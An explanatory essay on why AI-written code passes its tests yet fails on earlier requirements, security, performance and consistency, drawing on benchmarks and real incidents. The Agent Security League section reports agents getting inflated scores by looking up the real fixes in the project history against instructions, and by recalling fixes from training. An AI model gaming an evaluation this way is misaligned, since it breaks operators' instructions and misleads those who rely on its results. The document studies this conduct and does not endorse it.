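*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has coding agents extend their own programs repeatedly, so researchers can watch a program outgrow its first design. It contains 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In each problem, the agent writes a program from a description, then extends it to meet further descriptions. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files, and later stages add other languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic corrections. An agent that writes the first version for Python alone has to rewrite much of it later.

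The agents see examples but not the tests. At each stage the hidden tests check the new behaviour and repeat every test from earlier stages. None of the 15 models passed all the tests at every stage of any problem. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed them all at 29 of the 196 stages, or 14.8%. It passed all the tests for the new behaviour at 28.1% of stages, but at almost half of those stages at least one earlier requirement was failing. The figures do not show how many of these requirements had once worked, because an unrepaired mistake counts against every later stage.

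Newer models have improved little on this measure. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a public ranking of results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, at 32 of the 196 stages (16.3%). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passes the core tests, which check what the description states or shows outright, at 74% of stages, but passes all the tests at only 14.3%. A suite of only core tests would have accepted its work about five times as often as the full suite did.

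Orlanski and colleagues also measured two things that tests of behaviour do not examine. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity in functions with many branches, and verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, a program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 Python projects on GitHub. Telling the agents to write cleaner code improved the first version, but the code generally still got worse at about the same rate.

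Erosion had almost no correlation with whether an agent passed the next stage (−0.02) and only a weak correlation with the next stage's cost (0.17). So within three to eight stages, messy code did not noticeably cause more failures. It may matter more in programs that people maintain for years, but the benchmark cannot show this.

Other studies separate requirements that once worked from those that never did. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents built features in two to ten stages. Even when every stage had passed the tests for its new behaviour on completion, the whole feature failed at the end in 7.3% of runs. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 11.4% of requirements that had worked failed a later check. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Cuadron and Gupta (2026), agents received 20 requests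 in a row. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, work on a later request broke a test that had passed.

These rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things, but the number of requests also matters. If each request has a 2% chance of breaking something that worked, the chance that at least one of 20 requests does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

In the *FeatureArc* experiment, faults left over from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of failed later stages. In the stages that followed a failure, the agents did not notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. As a result, the tests for the latest stage were a poor guide to whether the whole feature worked. Of the 273 runs that passed them, 69 failed the tests for the complete feature.

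## Why do the gaps gather in security, performance, consistency and observability?

The `transfer` function passed its four tests but fell short on security, performance, consistency and observability. An example-based test usually checks only what one ordinary run returns or changes, and each of these properties depends on more than that. If this explains the gaps in general, production failures should gather in these four areas. The theory behind this explanation is solid, but studies of real incidents only partly support the prediction.

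### What one run can refute

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ = s₀s₁s₂…, and a run that ends as one that repeats its last state for ever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. They define two kinds:

- A safety property forbids some "bad thing". If a run violates it, there is a point in the run after which no continuation could satisfy the property. An example is "two programs never change the same record at the same moment".
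- A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. However a run has gone so far, some continuation would still satisfy the property. An example is "every request gets an answer in the end".

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, a function is correct in the usual sense if it never finishes with a wrong answer (safety) and always finishes (liveness).

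One run can refute a safety property if the bad thing happens and the test checks for it. A liveness property can't be refuted by any finite run, because an answer that hasn't come after an hour might still come a minute later. Testers get round this by setting a time limit. "An answer within two seconds" is a safety property, so one slow run is enough to refute it.

Many of the faults that the tests of `transfer` missed violate safety properties in this sense. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) classifies access control as a safety property, so a single run in which Ben moves Anna's money shows that access control has failed. A single run in which the server crashes and restarts with 30 missing likewise shows that money can disappear, but neither event happens in ordinary runs.

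### Why a leak takes two runs to show

Secrecy is harder to test. Suppose the bank limits every account to 10,000 euros and lets customers check whether a payment would fit:

```
function can_receive(account, amount):
    if account.balance + amount > 10000:  return "no"
    return "yes"
```

Ben may call this function on Anna's account, but he must not learn her balance. In one test Anna has 100, Ben asks about a payment of 30, and the answer is "yes". In another she has 9,990, Ben asks the same question, and the answer is "no". Both answers are right, and neither run shows a leak by itself, because a program that always gave that answer would produce the same run and reveal nothing.

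The leak appears only when someone compares the two answers. Ben did the same thing both times, but the answer changed with Anna's balance. By choosing amounts that halve the remaining range each time, he can work out her balance in whole euros with 14 questions.

Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this kind hyperproperties. If *T* is the set of a program's runs, the program has an ordinary property *P* when *T* ⊆ *P*, which a tester can judge run by run. A hyperproperty *H* is a set of sets of runs, and the program satisfies it when *T* ∈ *H*, so the runs must be judged together. In their example, a program outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing unpredictably, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If someone replaces it with a program that always outputs the secret bit, every run of the new program is one that the old program could have produced. Any check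 that accepts each of the old program's runs separately therefore also accepts the new program.

Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, puts both robustness and information flow in this class of requirements. Some limits on speed belong there too. Clarkson and Schneider show that "the mean response time over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty, and that no finite number of slow runs can refute it, since enough quick runs could still bring the mean down. In practice, a team has to measure a sample and draw a statistical conclusion from it.

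A tester can still check for the leak in `can_receive` by calling it twice, with different balances for Anna, and expecting the same answer. Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that if *k* runs are always enough to refute a safety requirement of this kind, the requirement is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of *k* copies of the program running side by side. The test of `can_receive` would fail even though the code contains no coding mistake, because any useful answer depends on the balance. The bank would have to either drop the feature or accept that it reveals something about Anna's balance.

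### What each kind of guarantee covers

| Property | What the guarantee covers | Why one ordinary run does not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | All requests and sequences of requests, including those an attacker chooses | The caller in the test is honest, and some leaks appear only when a tester compares runs |
| Performance | The range of loads and data sizes in production | With two accounts, even very inefficient code finishes at once |
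| Consistency | Every order in which operations can overlap, and every point at which a part can fail | The operation runs alone, from start to finish |
| Observability | The logs, metrics, traces and alerts that operators need, especially during a failure | Nothing goes wrong in the run, and the test checks other outputs |

Functional correctness also covers every input, so one example does not establish it either. But an ordinary example does check one of those inputs, and the test fails if the answer is wrong. The same example often provides no evidence about security, performance, consistency or observability.

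Observability differs from the other three because a test can easily capture what a program writes to its log and compare it with what operators need. The gap in observability comes mostly from people not writing such tests.

### Who asks for the tests

Teams write many of their tests from feature requests and bug reports. A request for refunds describes a customer who wants money back. It is unlikely to mention a stranger asking for someone else's refund, or an engineer who must find out why refunds have stopped. The people who most need security, performance, consistency and observability are customers whose accounts an attacker might empty, staff who run the service, and whoever pays for the servers, and they seldom take part in deciding what to build. Bug reports have a similar bias, since a customer who would notice a wrong balance cannot tell that someone else has seen it.

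In *What Bugs Live in the Cloud?* (2015), Gunawi, Do and colleagues found that the code that reads and writes users' data in six open-source distributed systems tended to be robust, because users exercise it constantly. Bugs often lingered in the code for starting up, recovering from failures and moving data between machines. Operators depend on that code, but it runs rarely and gets less rigorous testing.

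Columbia University's DAPLab saw a related problem among people who build applications by instructing coding agents and do not read the code. These users "describe requests based on what they see". In one journal application, a feature that summarised entries failed. The agent's code sent the error to a developers' log and showed the user only a message that the summary was still on its way. Neither group recorded who helped to decide what to test, so the organisational explanation is plausible but was not tested directly.

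### What the incident studies count

Gunawi and colleagues come closest to testing this clustering directly. They collected 21,399 issues submitted to the six projects between 2011 and 2014, kept the 3,655 they judged vital, and labelled each by the quality it concerned.

Two studies of Microsoft's services sort incidents by cause instead. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu, Lu and colleagues) examined severe incidents at Azure, the company's cloud platform. Colyer (2019), in a summary with the same title, gives the study's figures for the 112 incidents that software bugs caused over six months of 2018, about 40% of all severe incidents in that period. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examined 152 severe incidents at Teams, the messaging and meeting service, and Satarin (2023) reports the results in slides.

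| Study | Categories and shares |
|---|---|
| Gunawi and colleagues, 3,655 issues | Reliability 45%, performance 22%, availability 16%, security 8%, consistency 5%, others 4% |
| Liu and colleagues, 112 incidents | Handling of failures 31%, data formats 21%, timing 13%, wrong constants 7%, others 28% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 152 incidents | Code bugs 27.0%, failures of other services 16.4%, infrastructure 15.8%, deployment errors 13.2%, configuration 12.5%, database or network 10.5%, authentication 4.6% |

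In Gunawi and colleagues' data, security, performance and consistency together account for 35% of the quality labels, compared with 61% for reliability and availability. There is no category for observability. Logic errors were the most common type of software bug, at 29%, ahead of mistakes in handling errors, at 18%. These shares depend heavily on how researchers draw the categories. For example, consistency has only 5% of the quality labels, but lost, corrupted or outdated data make up 17% of the labels for the effects of software bugs.

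The Azure figures suggest a different grouping. Failure handling and timing account for 44% of the incidents caused by software bugs, and both involve conditions that don't arise in an ordinary run. In 17% of the failure-handling incidents, data became corrupt without any error.

Another 21% of the incidents involved data formats, and all but one of these involved several processes or machines. In a typical case, a service that used to return an empty list when it found nothing began to return a "not found" error, which broke other programs that relied on the list. Each program could have passed its own tests. So about two thirds of the incidents arose from failures, timing or mismatched data formats, any of which could damage consistency, speed or basic function.

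At Teams, about 60% of incidents came from something other than bugs in code or configuration, such as a faulty deployment or the failure of another service. Tests of the Teams code in isolation would probably have missed most of them. A missing alarm can delay the response to an outage but cannot start one, so missing observability does not appear among the causes. But 17% of the incidents lacked a monitor or the necessary measurements, which delayed detection considerably. Code bugs caused 70% of the incidents that had no monitor at all. That is only about nine incidents, but the researchers concluded that better testing would help more than monitoring when code changes.

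### An outage that one test could have prevented

Some of the largest outages begin with an ordinary functional error. On 12 June 2025 many of Google's cloud services failed around the world. Google's incident report, which one of its customers reproduces in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes the sequence:

1. On 29 May Google added a feature to Service Control, a program that checks whether requests to its cloud services are authorised and within their quotas. The new code did not handle errors properly.
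2. Google released the program region by region. The faulty code was "never exercised" during this release, because it ran only after a certain kind of policy change.
3. On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds.
4. Service Control reached the new code in every region, tried to use a value that was missing, and crashed repeatedly.

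A test that supplied a policy with blank fields would probably have exposed the fault in a single run, with no attacker, heavy load or unlucky timing. This is good evidence that serious failures do not come only from gaps in the four properties. The CrowdStrike failure began with a similar fault.

The other properties explain much of the damage that followed. Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40. But in one of the largest regions, all the copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they read from, so full recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. The programmers had not made the copies wait for random, increasing intervals before trying again.

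Google's status page was also down, and the company posted its first report about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers' monitoring ran on Google Cloud and failed too, which left them without any signal of what was happening. Classified by cause, this incident would be a functional error, but the reasons it lasted so long would fall under performance and observability.

A more recent failure has a similar mixture. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026, a configuration change to the service that filters requests to its Gemini AI models opened a code path that certain requests then triggered. The service lost capacity, and customers received overload errors for almost two hours. This time automated monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes, and they reversed the change.

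Functional errors are also prominent in research on coding agents. Columbia DAPLab built more than 15 applications with five AI tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. These include security holes and hidden errors, but also misapplied business rules. In one example, a shop should take 10% off any order over $40, but the agent's code instead discounts individual items that cost more than $40. The lab tested models available in November 2025, which stronger ones have since replaced, and its list does not rank the patterns by frequency.

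### Missing tests or costly failures?

The share of incidents in a category depends on how many faults programmers made, how many of those faults were removed by tests and other tools, how often users triggered the rest, and how serious the results were. Liu and colleagues warn that Microsoft's tools had already eliminated many types of bug, which may explain why they saw few configuration errors. A category's small share can therefore mean that testing for it works well.

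A category can also account for a large share of failures when most of its guarantees are tested. Suppose a program has 1,000 functional guarantees, of which 50 are untested, and 40 security guarantees, of which 20 are untested. If each untested guarantee is equally likely to break, there will be two and a half times as many functional failures as security failures, even though the team has tested 95% of the functional guarantees and only half of the security ones.

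All three studies also selected serious problems, so they provide little evidence about minor failures in untested code. They probably undercount security problems too, because an attacker who copies data has no reason to report the bug.

These studies therefore mostly measure serious failures, and they do not show that most of those failures fall into the four areas. There is better support for the narrower claim that tests of ordinary runs are weak evidence about anything that depends on attackers, heavy load, overlapping operations or failing parts. The Azure data show that such conditions cause a substantial share of severe incidents. To find out whether tests are scarcer in the four areas, researchers would have to list a program's guarantees of each kind, break them one at a time, and count how often a test failed.

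## Why can code pass its tests and still be insecure?

Most tests check that a program does something people want, such as moving 30 euros from Anna to Ben. Security consists largely of negative requirements, rules about what nobody may achieve, whatever they send to the program. A test can try one way of breaking such a rule and check that the program refuses, but the rule also forbids the ways the tester did not think of.

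### Rules about what must never happen

One such rule is that a stranger must not be able to take money out of Anna's account. Suppose the bank makes `transfer` check who is calling it, and adds a test in which Ben tries to move Anna's money and is refused. The test passes, but `refund` still does not check who is calling it. If another customer, Zoe, once paid Anna 30, Ben can request a refund of that payment, and 30 will leave Anna's account. The new test checks only `transfer`, but the rule applies to every function in the program, including those the bank has not written yet.

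A low failure rate doesn't protect software either, because an attacker who finds the request that triggers a flaw can send it at will. Missing protections are also easy to overlook because the software works the same for honest customers without them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 170 pieces of code from AI agents that had passed functional checks but were insecure. In 48.2% of them, the agent had left out a protection the code needed. The agents all used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, so the share may be different today.

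### Apple's "goto fail" bug

Programmers made this kind of mistake long before coding agents existed. In February 2014 Apple issued urgent updates for iPhones, iPads and Macs to fix a bug in the code that sets up encrypted connections, such as those between a browser and a bank's website.

When a browser connects, the website's server sends a certificate, a public document that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Anyone can copy a certificate, so the server also has to prove that it holds the secret half of the key. In the connections that the bug affected, the server did this by signing some data, and Apple's code had to check the signature. In simplified form, the code looked like this:

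```
if ((err = add_to_hash(server_data)) != 0)
    goto fail;
if ((err = add_to_hash(signed_data)) != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;                        /* the extra line */
if ((err = check_signature()) != 0)
    goto fail;

fail:
    return err;                       /* 0 means "no error" */
```

After each step, the code jumps to `fail` if something has gone wrong. One of these jumps appeared twice in a row. The indentation makes the second look like part of the `if` above it, but in C an `if` without braces controls only the next statement. The extra jump therefore always ran, skipping the signature check. Nothing had gone wrong up to that point, so `err` was still 0 and the function reported success.

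Genuine websites send correct signatures, so connections to them worked as before. Any test with a valid certificate and signature would have passed. But someone who controlled the network, such as the owner of a café's wifi, could pose as a bank by sending the bank's real certificate with an invalid signature.

A test could have caught the bug by having a server deliberately send a wrong signature and checking that the device refused the connection. Ordinary server software never sends a wrong signature deliberately, so someone would have had to build a faulty server for the test. Apple's programmers knew the device should refuse such a connection, since they had written the check, but they evidently had no test that failed when the check did not run.

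### SusVibes: features that people first wrote insecurely

A single famous bug cannot show how often working code is insecure. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, measured this for coding agents on a set of tasks called SusVibes. "Vibe coding" means asking an AI agent for software in ordinary language and hardly reviewing the code. The researchers built each task from a flaw that a human programmer had put into a real open-source project:

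1. They collected more than 20,000 changes that fixed vulnerabilities, and kept changes to Python projects that also altered the project's tests.
2. For each fix, they went back to the version just before it, in which the feature worked but was insecure.
3. An AI agent deleted the feature from that version. Another wrote a request for the feature that described what it should do and did not mention the flaw.
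4. The coding agent under evaluation received the request and the remaining code, and had to write the feature again.
5. The researchers ran the project's functional tests on the result, and then the security tests that the human programmers had added with their fix.

SusVibes includes a task only if the original insecure code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. In all 186 tasks, then, a person originally wrote the flaw and the functional tests missed it. Because tasks were selected this way, SusVibes cannot show what share of all flaws functional tests miss, but it does show that they have missed flaws covering 79 types of weakness.

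A task has 66.9 functional tests and 3.5 security tests on average. The security tests cover only the flaw that the project had just fixed, so the ratio does not measure how thoroughly these projects test security overall. The researchers checked all the security tests by hand and rewrote those that accepted only one particular solution, because they would have failed other secure ones.

They tested four models in three agent frameworks, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent produced working code most often. It passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions failed the security tests. Gemini 3 Pro, also in SWE-agent, had the highest rate of passing both, at 12.9%, and passed the functional tests on 37.1% of tasks.

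In one task, the agent had to write a password-checking function for the web framework Django. If an account has no usable password, the secure version performs a dummy calculation so that the refusal takes about as long as usual. The agent's version refused immediately. It returned the right answer and passed the functional tests, but an attacker who measures response times could find out which usernames exist. Like the leak in `can_receive`, this leak appears only when someone compares several runs.

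These scores do not show that agents write less secure code than people. The set includes only tasks on which the original programmers failed the security tests, so it leaves out the features that people wrote securely at the first attempt.

### How newer models do

Endor Labs, a security company, runs newer models on these tasks and publishes the results as the Agent Security League. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* advertises the company's own security product for coding agents beside the ranking, so the company has an interest in the outcome. The league's task set also differs from the published one. According to Compagna (2026), *Is AI Coding Safe?*, the league started from an earlier version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. The league now leaves a few tasks out of the score because their security tests require details that nobody could reasonably guess.

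Some of the league's early scores were too high. Agents could find the real fix in the project's stored history, and SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 163 of 200 tasks despite instructions not to. Other models had seen the fix in their training data and reproduced it, sometimes with the original programmer's comments. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the company rescored its results in June. The security score for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. Recall from training accounted for 137 of the 182 cases the company classed as cheating. The old scoring had also passed some solutions that failed the relevant security test.

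Scores have risen considerably since then. The September results in the table below come from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. The last row comes from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, published in November.

| Agent software and model | Passed functional tests | Passed security tests too | Secure share of working solutions |
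|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 56.9% |

The 56.9% in the last row is hard to compare with the other shares because the company counts solutions it removed as failures. It removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the real fix, compared with 16 for Fable 5.1, which probably explains most of the drop in the functional score. The company now puts Fable 5.1's share of secure solutions at 36.9%, the same as Fable 5.2's.

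*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports scores with and without fixes that the models recalled from memory. One could argue that recalled fixes should count, since programmers also use what they remember. With them included, Fable 5.1 scores 93.9% on functionality and 41.3% on security, and Opus 5 scores 92.2% and 46.4%, so about half or more of the working solutions still have the security flaw.

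Haynes gives an example of insecure code that passes its tests. The compiler for Vyper, a programming language for blockchains, translates programs into instructions that a machine can run. When a program replaced a list with a new one built from the old list's elements, the instructions stored the new length before copying the elements. The machine then checked each read against the new length instead of the old one, which allowed reads and writes beyond the end of the data. The fix is to copy the elements first and store the length last, but every functional test in the project passes even with the steps in the wrong order.

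Haynes compares accepting an agent's code after it passes its tests to flipping a coin. This overstates the risk for ordinary code, because the league includes only features in which someone has already made a security mistake, and most code changes offer fewer opportunities for one. However, each security test checks for one known flaw, so a solution that passes may contain others.

Models have improved more slowly on a test by another security vendor, Veracode, which asks them to write code where four common types of flaw are likely. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* reports that the average share of secure answers had risen from 56% to 62% by October 2026, the first marked improvement in over a year. Most of the gain came from one type of flaw, which models can avoid by recognising a familiar pattern.

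### Rebuilding Next.js against its own tests

Benchmark tasks are artificial in that nobody deploys the results. In February 2026 Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for many websites, released vinext, a program that an AI had written largely to satisfy an existing test suite. It replaces Next.js, Vercel's popular framework for building websites. Faulkner, the engineer who directed the work, puts its cost at about $1,100 in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*.

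Faulkner says the Next.js test suite helped make the project possible. The project copied tests directly from that suite and ended up with more than 1,700 tests of individual parts and 380 that drive a browser. For each task, the AI wrote the code and further tests. If the tests passed, the change went in. If not, the AI received the error messages and tried again. Other AI agents reviewed the changes. Faulkner still had to correct the AI regularly, because some of its code looked right but did not match what Next.js does.

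Within days, security researchers found serious flaws. Hacktron, which sells AI-driven security testing, describes in *vinext* (2026) how its own tool reported 45 problems in the code. A researcher confirmed 24 of them by hand and judged the four rated highest to be truly critical. According to Hacktron, Vercel's security team had independently reported some of the same bugs.

One of the flaws came from two layers of the program decoding the same web address. Addresses can contain characters in coded form, which a server has to decode. Next.js decodes each address once and uses the result everywhere. In vinext, one layer decoded the address, the website's access check ran on the result, and then another layer decoded it again. Certain addresses matched the administrators' pages only after the second decoding, so the access check let the request through and the later layer returned the page.

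Hacktron notes that each layer's code was correct on its own, so tests of the separate layers would pass. A test of the whole program would have revealed the flaw only if it had used an address that the two layers read differently, and a tester who knew to try that would already have suspected the flaw.

Another flaw involved an unwritten rule about saved responses. Frameworks save responses to reuse them for later requests, but Next.js does not share a saved response between users if the request carried login details. Hacktron writes that this rule grew out of failures in production, and that neither the documentation nor the Next.js tests mention it. Copying the test suite therefore did not give the AI the rule, and vinext could give one user's profile to another.

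A third flaw could mix up the sessions of people using a site at the same moment. The tests missed it because they sent one request at a time.

In Cloudflare's announcement of vinext, Faulkner called it experimental, said it was less than a week old and had not yet handled meaningful traffic, and advised caution in production. The announcement also said that customers were already running it in production, including for a test version of the US government site CIO.gov. After the reports, Cloudflare began to fix the flaws. Hacktron received no acknowledgement of its report but saw the fixes appear in the public code.

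It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Hacktron says first versions by human programmers are just as fragile, and Next.js has been through years of attacks and repairs that a week-old copy has not. The test suite covered much of what the Next.js developers had learned about features, but less of what they had learned about attacks.

### When the flaw is already known

A programmer who repairs a known flaw at least knows what to prevent. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) gave coding agents descriptions of 112 historical bugs in 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go or Rust. To check each repair, they ran the repaired program ten times on the input that had originally demonstrated the bug, then ran the project's existing tests, and finally ran the tests that the project's developers had added with their own fix.

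| Model | Original demonstration no longer works | Passes existing tests | Passes the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

The existing tests barely distinguish good repairs from bad ones. The weakest model's repairs passed them slightly more often than the strongest model's did. Of the Opus 4.7 repairs that stopped the original demonstration of the flaw, 32.7% failed the developers' new tests.

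The share of these repairs that left a security hole open may be less than a third, because the new tests also reject repairs that close the hole but break a feature. For example, one of the bugs was in the `range` function of PHP, a programming language for websites. The function lists the values between two endpoints, and it crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other was a list. The developers' repair stopped the crash and still allowed a number at one end and text at the other, which PHP permits. A cruder repair that refuses every mixture of types also stops the crash and passes the old tests, but it breaks websites that rely on mixed endpoints, so the new tests would reject it.

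According to TechRadar's *Shock horror* (August 2026), researchers at the password company 1Password had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,080 repairs for six recently published vulnerabilities. Only 26% fully solved the problem. Another 49.3% left at least one way to exploit the flaw, and 20.1% closed the hole but changed how the program behaved. Six vulnerabilities are too few to yield a general rate, but in this test incomplete repairs were much more common than repairs that closed the hole and changed the program's behavior.

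The Northwestern experiments also show that an agent's score depends on the information it is given. When Le and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the C and C++ projects, the share of repairs that stopped the demonstration rose from 72% to 92%. The share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, a difference of two repairs across the 25 C and C++ bugs. Le and colleagues warn that their bugs come from well-maintained projects and that some of the fixes may have been in the models' training data.

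### Do security instructions or training help?

A user could simply ask for secure code. In the SusVibes experiments, the agents already had a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger instructions with Claude 4 Sonnet:

| Instruction | Passed functional tests | Passed security tests too |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Choose the likely types of weakness from a list first, then write the code | 50.0% | 14.5% |
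| Avoid this type of weakness, which the researchers named | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Even agents told which type of weakness to avoid usually failed to write code that both worked and was secure. When agents had to choose the relevant types from a list, they picked about seven per task and still often missed the right one. Some solutions that had been correct and secure with a general security reminder stopped working, perhaps because the agent focused on security and neglected other requirements.

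More detailed guidance seems to work better. Secure Code Warrior, which sells training in secure programming, reported in November 2026 that vague instructions made little difference to more than 30 models, while curated sets of security rules cut its measure of risk by up to 70%. The average reduction was 54% for the safer half of the models and 34% for the riskier half. The company profits if customers believe such rules work, and its risk measure can't be compared with a SusVibes score.

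Independent researchers found a similar pattern in deployed software. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, randomly sampled 200 public web applications that AI agents had written almost entirely. They used AI tools to search the code and checked the reported problems themselves. They found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the applications, most often in access control, the handling of untrusted input, or login. The study had no matching sample of human-written applications, so the figure does not show how much AI added to the problem. Better prompts and agent software with built-in security guidance reduced the number of vulnerabilities but did not eliminate them.

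Another approach is to change the model itself. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) first compared a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a weaker one, Qwen 3.5 35B, on SusVibes tasks where both had written working code. The weaker model was less than half as likely to plan or test for the relevant security risk, and it often stopped once the functional tests passed.

The researchers then trained the weaker model to write ordinary features, write features with security guidance, work out security requirements from a plain request, and write security tests. Training on a similar number of examples without the last two tasks produced fewer secure solutions. Training only on examples of secure code improved the functional scores but did not reliably improve security, which suggests that the model had copied how the code worked without learning why it was safe.

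In a further stage, the model practised on tasks, earning 0.5 for each attempt that passed only the functional tests and 1 for each that also passed the security tests. An alternative method guided this practice with hints about the flaw, but it lowered functional scores on both sets of tasks that the researchers used to compare methods.

Training raised the share of secure solutions by 11.5 percentage points on SusVibes tasks with types of weakness it had not covered. It also raised functional scores on SusVibes by up to 13.6 points, so making code more secure does not have to make it work less well. Wang and colleagues trained only one model, much weaker than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether those would gain as much. The method also needs security tests for scoring, and somebody has to write those tests with a particular flaw in mind.

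## Why do tests miss code that is too slow?

A test that checks only the answer passes no matter how long the program takes to produce it. A tester can add a time limit, but most code is fast on the few rows of data that a test creates. Running times also vary from one run to the next, and people who ask for a feature rarely mention a time limit.

### Ten accounts and a million

Suppose the bank starts paying interest every month:

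```
function pay_interest():
    for each id in all_account_ids:
        account = find_account(id)
        change_balance(id, +interest(account))
```

`find_account`, which `transfer` also uses, reads one record to find the first account, two to find the second, and *n* to find the last of *n* accounts. Finding each account once therefore takes 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 reads. This growth is quadratic, so doubling the number of accounts roughly quadruples the work.

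The usual fix is an index, a sorted structure that lets the program rule out about half of the remaining accounts at each step. The table compares the two methods, assuming that each record or step takes a microsecond and ignoring the time that `change_balance` takes.

| Accounts | Records read one by one | Time | Steps with an index, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 0.06 milliseconds | 40 | 0.04 milliseconds |
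| 1,000 | 500,500 | 0.5 seconds | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 100,000 | about 5 billion | 83 minutes | 1.7 million | 1.7 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | 5.8 days | 20 million | 20 seconds |

With ten accounts, both versions pay the right interest and finish immediately. A bank with a thousand customers would have no trouble, so the slow version could run for years before anyone complained.

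Programmers keep test data small because creating a million accounts before every test would make the suite too slow to run on each change.

### Why a time limit is hard to set

The same code takes a different time on each run, because other programs compete for the processor and the processor speeds up and slows down. Suppose running times vary with a standard deviation of 10%, and a change makes the code 5% slower. If a tester runs each version *k* times and compares the averages, the difference has a standard error of 10% × √(2/*k*). For the 5% slowdown to be three times that error, the tester must run each version 72 times. A test that times one run would need a limit loose enough to allow for the noise, so it would usually miss a 5% slowdown.

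A program's settings can affect its measured speed far more than noise does. In *The Dangers and Complexities of SQLite Benchmarking*, Purohith, Mohan and Chidambaram changed one setting of SQLite, a small database that programmers build into other software, and its measured speed changed by a factor of 11.8. Changing several settings changed the speed by a factor of up to 28. They found that academic papers often don't report these settings.

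Somebody also has to choose the time limit. The request for `pay_interest` was that customers should receive interest, and a programmer could reasonably guess that the job should finish overnight. For a single `transfer`, one person might accept three seconds and another only a tenth of a second.

### A database lookup 20,000 times too slow

In March 2026 the newsletter Vagabond Research published timings of an AI-written version of SQLite in the programming language Rust. The rewrite passed its own tests, but looking up rows by primary key (the column that identifies each row) in a table of 100 rows took 1,815 milliseconds, compared with 0.09 for the original. That is about 20,000 times as long, far more than differences in settings would normally explain.

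Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, identified the program as FrankenSQLite, one developer's project. It is unrelated to the company Turso's own rewrite of SQLite in Rust, which Turso describes in *Introducing Limbo*.

Much of the problem lay in the query planner, the part of a database that decides how to find the rows a user asks for. SQLite stores an ordinary table as a search tree sorted by a hidden number, the rowid. According to SQLite's documentation, a column declared as `INTEGER PRIMARY KEY` becomes another name for that number, so SQLite can find the row with `id` 5 by going straight down the tree. The rewrite had a marker for such columns, called `is_ipk`, but the planner did not use it to recognise the primary key, so the program found the same row by reading through the whole table.

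With 100 rows, a scan reads up to 100 rows, while a search that halves the possibilities at each step needs up to seven steps. The scan is therefore roughly 14 times as much work, so other costs must explain most of the factor of 20,000. A Hacker News reader pointed out that the rewrite forced data onto the disk after every statement, a slow operation that databases try to do sparingly. In a table of a million rows, the scan alone would multiply the work by about 50,000.

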